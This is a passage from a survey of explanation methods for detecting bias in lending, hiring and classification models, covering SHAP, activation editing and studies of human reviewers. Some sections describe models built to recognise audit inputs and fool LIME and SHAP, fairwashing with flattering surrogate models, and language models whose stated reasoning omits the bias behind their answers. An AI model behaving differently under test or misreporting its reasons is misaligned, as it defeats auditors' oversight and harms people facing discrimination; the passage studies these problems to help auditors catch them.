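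Deleting the postcode may not close the gap either. Deck and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between inputs, and a model trained without postcodes may recover much of the same information from, say, the applicant's bank branch and previous employer. To find out, the lender would have to retrain the model without the postcode and measure the disparity again.

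A small contribution from race does not prove that a model is fair. Some papers in the survey took the low importance of a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal selection rates. But a model that never receives an applicant's race will always give it a contribution of zero, even if proxies for race affect its predictions. A large contribution is not necessarily unfair either. In university admissions, applicants who can afford to retake a standardized test may get higher scores than equally able applicants who can't. A model that uses the applicant's group could correct for this, and removing the attribute because of its large SHAP contribution would then make predictions for poorer groups worse.

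### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For a refused applicant x, the software looks for the application x′ that minimizes

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / sⱼ, subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5

Dividing each change by sⱼ, a measure of how much input j normally varies, lets the analyst compare a thousand dollars of income with a year of employment. The analyst can also rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. The search might find that the applicant would have got the loan with another $6,000 of income.

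Counterfactual explanations can reveal a disparity that selection rates don't show. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of applicants in each of two groups, but the typical refused applicant needs another $2,000 of income in one group and another $10,000 in the other. Refused applicants in the second group would typically find it harder to get approved. Deck and colleagues describe research that measures this difference, but they also cite work showing that a developer can manipulate counterfactual explanations to conceal it.

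A more common test for bias is to change only the protected attribute and run the model again. If the decision changes, the attribute affected it, which is strong evidence of direct discrimination. An unchanged decision is only weak evidence of fairness. The lender's model doesn't receive the applicant's race, so the test can't change its decision. Even if the model did receive race, changing it would leave the applicant's postcode, school and employment history the same. The test would therefore miss the harm done by proxies, which arises because racial groups differ in these other recorded facts.

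A more demanding test changes both the protected attribute and whatever depends on it. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, used this test and a simpler one, which changes the attribute alone, on models that make predictions from tables of data. For the more demanding test, they gave a language model each person's record and asked it to alter any other facts that the change would plausibly have affected, while avoiding stereotypes. They supplied no rules about which facts depend on which, so the assumptions that any such test needs came from the language model's general knowledge. Nobody can observe the life a person would have led as a member of another race, and Anderson and colleagues accept that their results depend on the assumed causes. Some critics in the survey by Deck and colleagues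 object to any test that changes a person's sex and works out the effects, because many of these supposed effects are part of what being a man or a woman means in a society.

### Models that people can read

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for a handful of facts and compares the total with a cut-off. A lender might award 30 points for an income above $40,000 and 20 points for two years in the same job, subtract 25 points for certain postcodes, and approve anyone with at least 40. An applicant who meets both the income and job criteria scores 50 and gets the loan, but living in one of those postcodes would reduce the score to 25 and lead to a refusal.

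An explainable boosting machine replaces the fixed points with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Some versions of the model also include terms for pairs of inputs. To learn the curves, the software fits a very small decision tree to one input, then another to the next, and each tree corrects a little of the remaining error. It goes through the inputs thousands of times, then adds up the trees for each one. A reviewer can plot the curves and might notice, for example, that scores drop sharply once a gap in employment exceeds six months. If most applicants with such gaps are women returning from parental leave, this drop could explain a disparity by sex.

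The reviewer can test this idea by flattening the curve, scoring every applicant again and computing the new impact ratio. The result is exact for that model, because the curves are the model. LIME gives only an approximation, which may be unfaithful to the model or even manipulated to mislead.

Readable models do not make proxies obvious, though. The curve for employment gaps does not show which applicants have gaps, so the reviewer still needs data on applicants' sex. When two inputs carry similar information, the software may divide the effect between them arbitrarily, and two harmless-looking curves can together produce a large disparity. A model with several hundred curves is also hard to read. For images or free text, developers rarely have a readable model that performs as well as a neural network.

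### Separating direct discrimination from proxies

A developer cannot use any of the methods described so far to determine how much weight a postcode deserves. Grabowicz and colleagues approach this problem by distinguishing the influence an input had on past decisions from the influence it gains when a developer removes the protected attribute. They call this change in influence induced discrimination.

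In their example, loan officers set interest rates. The officers start from 10%, charge less to applicants with higher salaries, and discriminate by race, subtracting one percentage point for white applicants and adding one for others. They ignore postcodes. Half the applicants are white, average salaries do not differ by race, and 75% of white applicants live in wealthy areas, compared with 25% of the others. For people on an average salary, three models give the following rates.

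| | White, wealthy area | White, poor area | Non-white, wealthy area | Non-white, poor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained with race | 9% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| Model trained without race | 9.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Model trained with race, then averaged over race | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on all the data reproduces the officers' discrimination. If the developer deletes race before training, the model starts to use the postcode because people in poor areas paid more on average, even though the postcode played no part in the officers' decisions. The racial gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, but white applicants in poor areas pay more than before.

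Grabowicz and colleagues propose keeping race as an input during training, so that the model attributes the effect of the officers' discrimination to race rather than to postcode. To score a new applicant with ordinary inputs x, the developer runs the model ŷ(x, z) once for each race z and averages the results, weighting each by that race's share of the population. The resulting score does not depend on the applicant's race.

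In simulations that gradually increased the correlation between race and another input, ordinary training without race gave that input more and more influence. The averaging method kept its influence steady and produced a smaller gap between the groups' selection rates. On three real datasets, including the COMPAS data, most competing methods achieved smaller gaps than the averaging method, but they were significantly less accurate and either used the protected attribute in their decisions or changed the influence of a correlated input.

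This follows from the method's aim of preserving the influence of every input except the protected attribute. It leaves in place any disparity that comes from salaries, for example. A lender might defend that disparity as a business necessity, much as the University of California, Berkeley, could attribute its lower admission rate for women to the departments they had applied to. But if employers had discriminated in setting salaries, the lender would first have to correct the salary figures. The calculation cannot determine which inputs are legitimate. It also assumes that the data include every factor that influenced both the inputs and the decisions, which is hard to verify outside a simulation.

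### Inside a neural network

A language model that screens résumés can infer an applicant's race from a name, a college or wording, even without a field for race. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for that inference inside the network. Each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly they represent the concept.

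The best-known use of this approach in hiring is Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple tests, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

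With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. When Meta was the employer, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Race and gender never appeared in the models' written reasoning, even when changing the name had changed the decision.

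To reduce the gaps in four open models, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations. They ran each model on a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged its activations for white-associated and Black-associated inputs. The difference between the two averages, scaled by how much each number normally varies, gave a direction u for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. If v is an activation and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, the edited activation is

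v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If white-associated inputs average 4 along the direction and Black-associated inputs average 2, the edit moves every input to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer and to every word or part of a word.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. This result is the study's strongest evidence that race caused the disparity. A college could also signal prestige or location, but the researchers had found the direction in unrelated scenarios that identified race by other means, and neutralizing it still removed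 most of the gap.

These experiments covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The direction of the bias also varies between systems. Wilson and Caliskan's simulations found discrimination against Black men, whereas *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that ten favoured women, two showed no gender gap, and one, the older GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men. Few employers could apply the remedy themselves. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that editing activations requires the model's weights, and that customers who use a closed model through its vendor's interface can do little more than change the prompt.

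Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" in hospital notes, and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening this feature made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, while strengthening features for white patients had little effect. The method uncovered an association that a hospital would want to know about.

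Removing the bias was harder. When the smaller model invented case histories of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Deleting the feature reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But in five tests with more realistic clinical tasks, deleting all the race features the researchers could find had no effect in three and a very small effect in two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that complex tasks may entangle race with clinical concepts. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite pattern, with instructions failing and editing the model working. The two teams used different editing methods and tasks, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

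Editing a model's activations can even widen a disparity. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend books, films and games to users who differed only in their stated gender, age or race. Editing the activations made the models' internal representations of these users up to eight times more alike, but the recommendations diverged further in every condition tested. Anyone who edits a model therefore has to measure its decisions again.

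Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) also found internal differences in a model whose decisions showed no disparity. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, they gave a Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a typically Black or white name. The approval rates were 27.1% and 27.3%, and the model made different decisions in only 22 pairs. But the average difference between the two sets of activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. Adding a large multiple of this difference at the middle layers made the model reject nearly all of 32 previously approved applications with white names. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for rejected applications with Black names seldom led to approval.

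Such large pushes take a model far from its normal state, and they show only that information about race could change its decisions. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But these differences were also much smaller, so they would have had less effect whatever they represented. In another model, Qwen2.5, approvals of applicants with Black names changed most easily.

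Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, reused the hiring task from Karvonen and Marks with three smaller models. They found a direction for expertise by comparing statements from experts and novices, and moving activations along it changed the share of candidates the models would hire. They report that race and gender affected a candidate's position along this direction even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. This evidence is weaker because, in one summary of a related experiment in which the models answered questions from people in various occupations, they report no significant differences by race or gender. Also, in one of the three models, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones.

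A difference in activations is a reason for more testing, because a few sentences about an employer were enough to produce large gaps in models that had passed simpler tests. The difference is not itself a disparity, since nobody gains or loses a loan because of it, so the most direct test is to measure decisions with the prompts and documents the deployer will use.

### Wrong labels and missing people

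All these methods describe a model, but two of the main sources of bias lie outside it. One is label bias, which would arise if the lender's staff wrote off late payers from group B sooner than those from group A. A model trained on the resulting records might learn that living in group B's neighbourhoods predicts default. SHAP would then give those postcodes a large negative contribution, correctly describing how the model reached its scores. But accurate records of real defaults could produce the same contribution, so it wouldn't show whether the records were biased.

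The lender would have to find out how its staff decide that a loan has defaulted, for instance by comparing what happened to customers from each group who were equally late with their payments. Checking whether postcodes predict repayment within each group would not help, because that check relies on the records of those decisions.

The other source of disparity is a shortage of data about some groups. LIME and SHAP will produce an explanation for any applicant, including one from a community that hardly appears in the training records. The feature contributions still add up, but they don't show that the model is extrapolating. To find the shortage, someone has to count the records and compare them with the population the model will serve.

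In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models that had undergone alignment, the later stage of training that teaches them to follow human norms, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of models with and without this training, alignment increased the advantages for women and Black candidates and the penalty for disabled candidates.

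The researchers then examined the internal representations of Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published its training data. In the final layers, alignment had shifted the representations of women and Black candidates towards hiring and that of disabled candidates slightly away from it. This showed where the model had changed but not why, so Wang and colleagues looked for a possible explanation in 110,295 training examples from the safety part of the alignment data. Examples about how people perceive or treat disabled people were 22% rarer than the equivalent examples for gender and 33% rarer than those for race. For examples that argued for equal standing, the gaps were larger, at 34% and 40%. The shortage fits the results but does not prove that the missing examples caused the penalty. A more direct test would be to add such examples, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks.

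## Checking whether an explanation can be trusted

An explanation can misdescribe a model for several reasons, each of which calls for a different check. A dishonest company may build a model that misleads the explanation method, or publish an explanation that describes a different, fairer model. Even if everyone is honest, the method may measure something other than what the reviewer wants to know.

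### Models that recognise a test

LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial variations of a real case, many of which look nothing like a real applicant. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a company could exploit this. They combined a discriminatory model, a harmless model and a detector trained to tell real records from artificial ones. The discriminatory model handles records that the detector classifies as real, and the harmless model handles the rest. The explanation therefore mostly describes the harmless model, even though real people face discrimination.

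In the test on the COMPAS data, the discriminatory model rated all Black defendants high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The table shows the share of cases in which the attack made a harmless input rank first instead of the protected attribute.

| Data | Protected attribute | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Real decisions left unchanged by the attack on SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
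| Crime in 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME changed none of the decisions on real records. The attack on SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of them, because the detector misclassified some real records as artificial. Running both methods is an easy precaution because attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP sometimes worked against LIME too.

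Computing selection rates from real decisions is a better check. The model in the COMPAS test gave no Black defendant a low-risk rating, so its impact ratio was 0, which an ordinary bias audit would have caught. The attack is dangerous mainly when a regulator accepts explanations in place of outcome data.

A later defence, described in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022), has the auditor collect real cases independently and run the model on them. For each artificial case, the auditor compares the model's answer with its answers for the most similar real cases. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model behaves differently on artificial cases. Setting aside the suspicious answers exposed the inputs that the attack had hidden. Other defences generate more realistic artificial cases, which are harder for a detector to recognise.

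In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) replicated the COMPAS attack and found that multiplying each input's LIME and SHAP values made the bias harder to hide. They did not test an attack designed for the combined method, so a company might still defeat it with one.

*ExpProof* (2025) uses cryptography instead. The company publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights without revealing them, then proves that each decision and its LIME explanation came from those weights. This would stop a company from substituting another model during an audit. But a single network that had learned to treat artificial inputs differently could still pass, because its decisions and explanations would all come from the committed weights.

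### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means creating a false impression that a model is fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) did this by searching for a simple model that agrees with most of an unfair model's decisions but has a smaller disparity between groups. A company could then present the simple model as an explanation of the unfair one.

High agreement is weak protection against this. The lender from the earlier examples approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. Suppose it publishes a scorecard that matches all its decisions except 60 refusals in group B, which the scorecard would approve. The scorecard matches 96% of the lender's 1,500 decisions, yet it approves 56% of each group. Calculating agreement separately for each group would expose the problem, because agreement is 100% in group A but only 88% in group B.

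Aïvodji and colleagues searched for short lists of if-then rules that minimized

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × disparity + λ × number of rules

A larger β puts more weight on appearing fair. In census data, a model that predicted who earned over $50,000 had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list agreed with 90.8% of the model's predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On the COMPAS data, a rule list had a racial gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but it agreed with only 74.8% of the model's predictions, so it would hide the model's bias less convincingly.

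Explanations for individuals were easier to fake. The researchers looked at 2,634 women who were predicted to have a low income, in cases where the census model treated men and women with similar records differently. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction but showed no gap between the sexes among similar people. A woman given such an explanation could not tell from her own case that anything was wrong.

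In the later study *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that these misleading explanations also worked for new cases and other models. They proposed calculating the range of disparities among all the simple models that agree closely with the original. If the range is wide, a company can easily choose a flattering explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations alone.

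An auditor can instead measure the disparity in the original model's decisions, but a company may falsify those too. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers an auditor who can query a system only through an interface the company provides. If the company alters its answers enough to pass the fairness test, no analysis of those answers can reveal the deception. The auditor needs a second source outside the company's control, such as the decisions ordinary users see.

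The two sources need not match perfectly. Suppose an auditor can predict the interface's answer from the second source with 94.2% accuracy. An honest company would then produce mismatches in 5.8% of checks. If the company alters a share γ of its answers, the expected rate of mismatches is

γ × 0.942 + (1 − γ) × 0.058

If a tenth of the answers are altered, the mismatch rate is 14.6%, so 127 checks would produce about 19 mismatches instead of 7. In a test on census data, where the auditor inferred people's sex from their names with this accuracy, 127 checks gave a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor must estimate the accuracy independently, because a company that supplied the figure could pass off its manipulation as errors in matching.

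### What an attribution leaves open

An honest explanation can still mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if an input changed. Suppose two models use only income, and applicants are split evenly among the four incomes below.

| Income | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

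When a model has only one input, that input's SHAP contribution is the applicant's score minus the average score. For someone earning $40,000, income therefore contributes −0.1 in both models. But another $10,000 would raise the applicant's score to 0.5 in model 1 and lower it to 0.3 in model 2.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. Second, if a model adds together separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference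 case to the real one.

The theorem also requires many possible input values close to the applicant's, a reference group that includes values further away, and a type of model flexible enough to respond differently in different ranges, as neural networks usually are. Under these conditions, a reviewer who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of predicting better than chance whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. For any test based on the attribution, the guaranteed true positive and true negative rates add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

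This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might work better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other methods that use only small changes to the input did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

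Attributions still have several uses despite the theorem. They are reliable for linear models, and SHAP values can divide a gap in average scores among the inputs, although they may not predict how changing the inputs would affect the gap. The theorem also doesn't cover an input with only two possible values, for which a reviewer can try the other value.

For other inputs, the reviewer can run the model repeatedly. Suppose the score never changes faster than the input, and the reviewer wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the score by at least 0.01. Five random test values give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, according to a formula derived by Bilodeau and colleagues. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 runs, which is practical for a small credit model but requires a lot of computation for a large language model.

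### Why two methods disagree

In model 1, LIME would give income a positive coefficient for the applicant earning $40,000, because a slightly higher income raises the score. SHAP would give income a negative contribution, because the applicant scores below average. Both are correct, but LIME measures the effect of small changes, while SHAP compares the applicant with others. Two SHAP analyses can also give different results if they use different reference groups. If the reference group included only people earning $30,000, income would contribute +0.1 instead of −0.1.

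Correlated inputs are another cause of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a postcode and a bank branch carry almost the same information, and the lender trains two equally accurate models, one relying on the postcode and the other on the branch. If the ranking stays the same for both models, it is wrong about one of them. Reporting the two inputs as a group avoids the problem but does not show which matters more.

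These disagreements let companies choose which explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group. Auditors can limit this choice by fixing the method, the reference group and the settings before anyone sees the results.

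### A test on hate-speech classifiers

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of explanation methods as tools against bias. It covers five models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and gave the other three, Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, only instructions. The comments came from two public datasets and mentioned a race, gender or religion.

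The researchers measured bias in a prediction by replacing the words that identified one group with words for another and recording how much the model's probability changed. They applied 16 variants of explanation methods to the original comments and noted the largest attribution, positive or negative, given to any identity word. If a method detects bias, this attribution should be larger where the swap changes the probability more. The table gives some of the correlations for race.

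| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: remove each word and measure the size of the change | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention: the weight the network gives each word | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient: sensitivity to each word, by overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient: sensitivity to each word, averaged with signs | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods detected bias well in BERT but only moderately in Qwen3-4B. They could still be useful for deciding which predictions to review. Swapping the identity words moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the larger gradients, and by 0.09 in the other half. Standard tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model did not show which methods would detect bias well.

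Occlusion may have an advantage here because it removes identity words, which is much like swapping them. A reviewer who has a list of identity words could also run the swap test directly. But the explanations worked almost as well with a short list of pronouns as with 222 words for each gender, which helps when a full list is impractical.

Explanations were less reliable for choosing the fairest model. The researchers compared seven versions of each older model and four prompts for each newer one, ranking them by their average reliance on identity words. A direct swap test on the same comments ranked the prompts perfectly, and no explanation method consistently matched it. Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to reduce bias also change how attributions behave, making comparisons between models less meaningful than comparisons within one. Neither the explanations nor the swap test predicted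 gaps in error rates between groups better than chance.

For the last experiment, they penalized the older models during training for relying on identity words:

total loss = classification loss + α × reliance on identity words

With Integrated Gradients as the measure of reliance, the racial gap in the share of toxic comments that BERT missed fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the accuracy gap between the groups rose from 1.6 points to at least 3.3. Other methods also reduced several kinds of bias with little loss of accuracy.

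If a model was trained with a penalty based on one explanation method, a reviewer should check it with a different one. Attention became much worse at detecting bias after the researchers used it in the penalty, whereas occlusion remained effective.

A model can pass a swap test and still be biased. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words exchanged reduced the average effect of a swap from 3.2 points to 0.5, but the racial gap in missed toxic comments widened from 10.0 points to 18.5.

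### Written reasoning

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) first showed, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that these explanations can omit a social bias that affected the answer. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, models gave answers that fitted stereotypes but gave other reasons for them.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research on models trained to reason at length, some of which denied seeing a hint in the prompt that had changed their answer. The models in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments likewise did not mention race or gender in their stated reasoning.

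Asking the model directly whether it was biased is no better. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced each of 4,000 classifications it had made of comments about race, and it answered yes for 86. Swapping the identity words changed the probability by an average of 0.07 points in those 86 cases, compared with 2.59 points in the rest. The model had failed to flag nearly all of its biased predictions, and had flagged some of its least biased ones.

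*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can faithfully describe real steps without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a deception. But someone looking for discrimination needs to know about the omitted influence, and cannot treat reasoning that doesn't mention race as evidence that race had no effect.

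### Testing a method before relying on it

A reviewer can test an explanation method on a bias whose cause is already known:

1. Make two copies of the model and plant a bias in one of them, for example by subtracting 0.1 from the score of everyone in ten chosen postcodes.
2. Run the explanation method on both copies with the same settings. Count how often it identifies the postcode as a cause of the lower scores, and how often it raises the same alarm about the unaltered copy.
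3. If the method passes, apply it to the real model, using records of real applicants.
4. Change the suspected input in those records, run the model again, and measure how many decisions change and what happens to the selection rates.

The planted bias should be about as large as the disparity under investigation. The race-only model that Slack and colleagues built is easy to detect when its bias isn't disguised, and a method that detects it could still miss a small penalty spread across several proxies. In the final step, the reviewer should change related proxies together, because changing one at a time may have little effect.

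## Showing explanations to the people who decide

A developer investigating a model can run an explanation method thousands of times, but a loan officer or recruiter usually sees one explanation at a time, next to the model's recommendation for one person. Many advocates of explanation methods expect this to be enough, because they think someone who can see a discriminatory reason will overrule the recommendation.

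For this to work, the loan officer has to do four things. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant from group B mainly because of their postcode. The officer must realise that the postcode stands in for the group, and must consider this unfair rather than shrewd. The officer must then overturn only the mistaken refusals, since most of the people refused in group B would default. The officer must also not add their own bias.

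Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, can stop this process at any point. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers have tested the four steps in experiments, mostly with crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay.

### Noticing the bias

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 crowd workers to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loan records came from a real lending site, but the researchers assigned each applicant an invented gender and arranged the data so that women repaid less often. Among the applicants shown to participants, the model predicted timely repayment for 40% of women and 60% of men, an impact ratio of 0.67. Some participants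 saw only the prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered it. These facts included the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's college, which could be a women's college, for the rest.

When gender was among the facts, participants who saw a chart rated the model as less fair than those who did not. When the college replaced gender, the chart did not significantly change the ratings. Some participants thought the college's bar in the chart showed how good the college was, and wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college.

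The charts helped people recognise unfairness, but they also made people go along with it more. Whether the model used gender or the college, participants with a chart approved fewer women than participants without one, and the ratio of women's approval rate to men's fell. Participants in every condition still approved women and men at more equal rates than the model alone did. Following the model made participants more accurate when measured against the study's records, because the researchers had built lower repayment by women into the data.

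Bias is harder to notice when the explanation doesn't mention it. In *When Bias Backfires* (2025), Kuhl and Bush had people act as hiring managers and choose between two candidates 60 times. During the middle 20 choices, a simulated AI assistant recommended a candidate, always favouring the same gender when a man competed with a woman. About half the participants also received a counterfactual explanation, for example that the other candidate would have been recommended with a higher education score.

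When the study ended, only 8 of the 294 participants whose data the researchers kept reported any systematic bias. Others may have noticed the bias without mentioning it, because the researchers asked only an optional question about whether participants had noticed anything about the tool. But when the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed about 70% of the recommendations, and the explanations did not significantly change that rate.

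The explanations unsurprisingly did not help, because the candidates' gender determined the recommendation and the software then looked for a score on which the candidate it had not recommended was weaker. A real company could mislead its recruiters in the same way, perhaps without meaning to, if its explanations were limited to qualifications.

### Judging it unfair

Not everyone objects when they can see that a model uses a protected attribute. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 crowd workers to rate the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend, made by a model fitted to the COMPAS data. Each person judged six cases with one of four kinds of explanation. Two kinds described the model or its training data in general. The other two explained the defendant's own case, one by comparing it with similar past cases and the other by stating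 what change would have altered the prediction.

Explanations of the defendant's own case drew more attention to predictions that depended on race. But telling participants that a Black defendant would have been predicted to be low-risk if he had been white lowered fairness ratings only among those who already thought it wrong to use race. A third of the participants considered using race fair or were neutral. A reviewer can learn from an explanation what a model does, but whether they see that as a fault depends on their own views.

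A financial incentive may also discourage people from objecting. *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023) describes an experiment in which 459 crowd workers bid for one-night stays in New York on behalf of clients. Most of them had help from a model that predicted the lowest price each host would accept. Some also saw the listing's details, including the host's race, coloured by SHAP value. In one of the model's two versions, the colours showed that a Black host's race noticeably lowered the predicted price, while in the other, race had very little effect.

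Explanations made the bids more unequal. Each participant bid on two closely matched listings, one with a Black host and one with a white host. Among participants who saw only the model's prediction, the median difference between the two bids was zero. Among those who also saw an explanation, the median bid to the Black host was lower by 3.6% of the client's budget, or about $7 on a budget of $200. These medians combine the two versions of the model.

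The researchers suggest that participants took the model's bias for a real pattern in the market. In a sense they were right, because Black hosts in the data charged an average of $135, compared with $162 for white hosts with similar listings. Participants earned more if they bid as low as the host would accept, so they gained by offering Black hosts less. A loan officer whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults may have a similar incentive to accept a discriminatory reason that seems to predict defaults well.

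### Overriding the right cases

A reviewer who distrusts a model can overrule it more often without getting better at judging when to do so. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and paid them a small bonus for every correct answer. Each biography came with an AI recommendation, and six of the 14 recommendations were wrong. In line with gender stereotypes, the AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

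A third of the participants saw no explanation. For the others, LIME highlighted the words behind the recommendation of one of two models. The models gave the same answers, but one relied on words related to the jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

Participants who saw gendered words highlighted considered the model less fair than those who saw job-related words, and overrode it more often. They were no better at spotting its mistakes. Their accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 59.5% without explanations and 56.9% with job-related words, and these differences were not statistically significant. But they made different kinds of errors, because they became more willing to classify a woman as a professor, whether or not she was one, and a man as a teacher.

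Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, because mistakes about women became rarer and mistakes about men became more common. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, although the recommendations were identical.

The gendered highlights brought error rates closer to equal. But participants were reacting to the highlighted words, not to signs that a particular recommendation was wrong. The same reaction would lead them to override a model that used gender to correct an existing bias, and to trust a biased model that relied on innocent-looking proxies. In the group with gendered highlights, participants who considered the model least fair overrode it most, but the ratio of useful to harmful overrides was about the same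 at every level of trust.

These results also show why counting agreements is a poor way to measure automation bias. Following a correct recommendation is not a mistake, so researchers need to record separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

### Professionals and their own preferences

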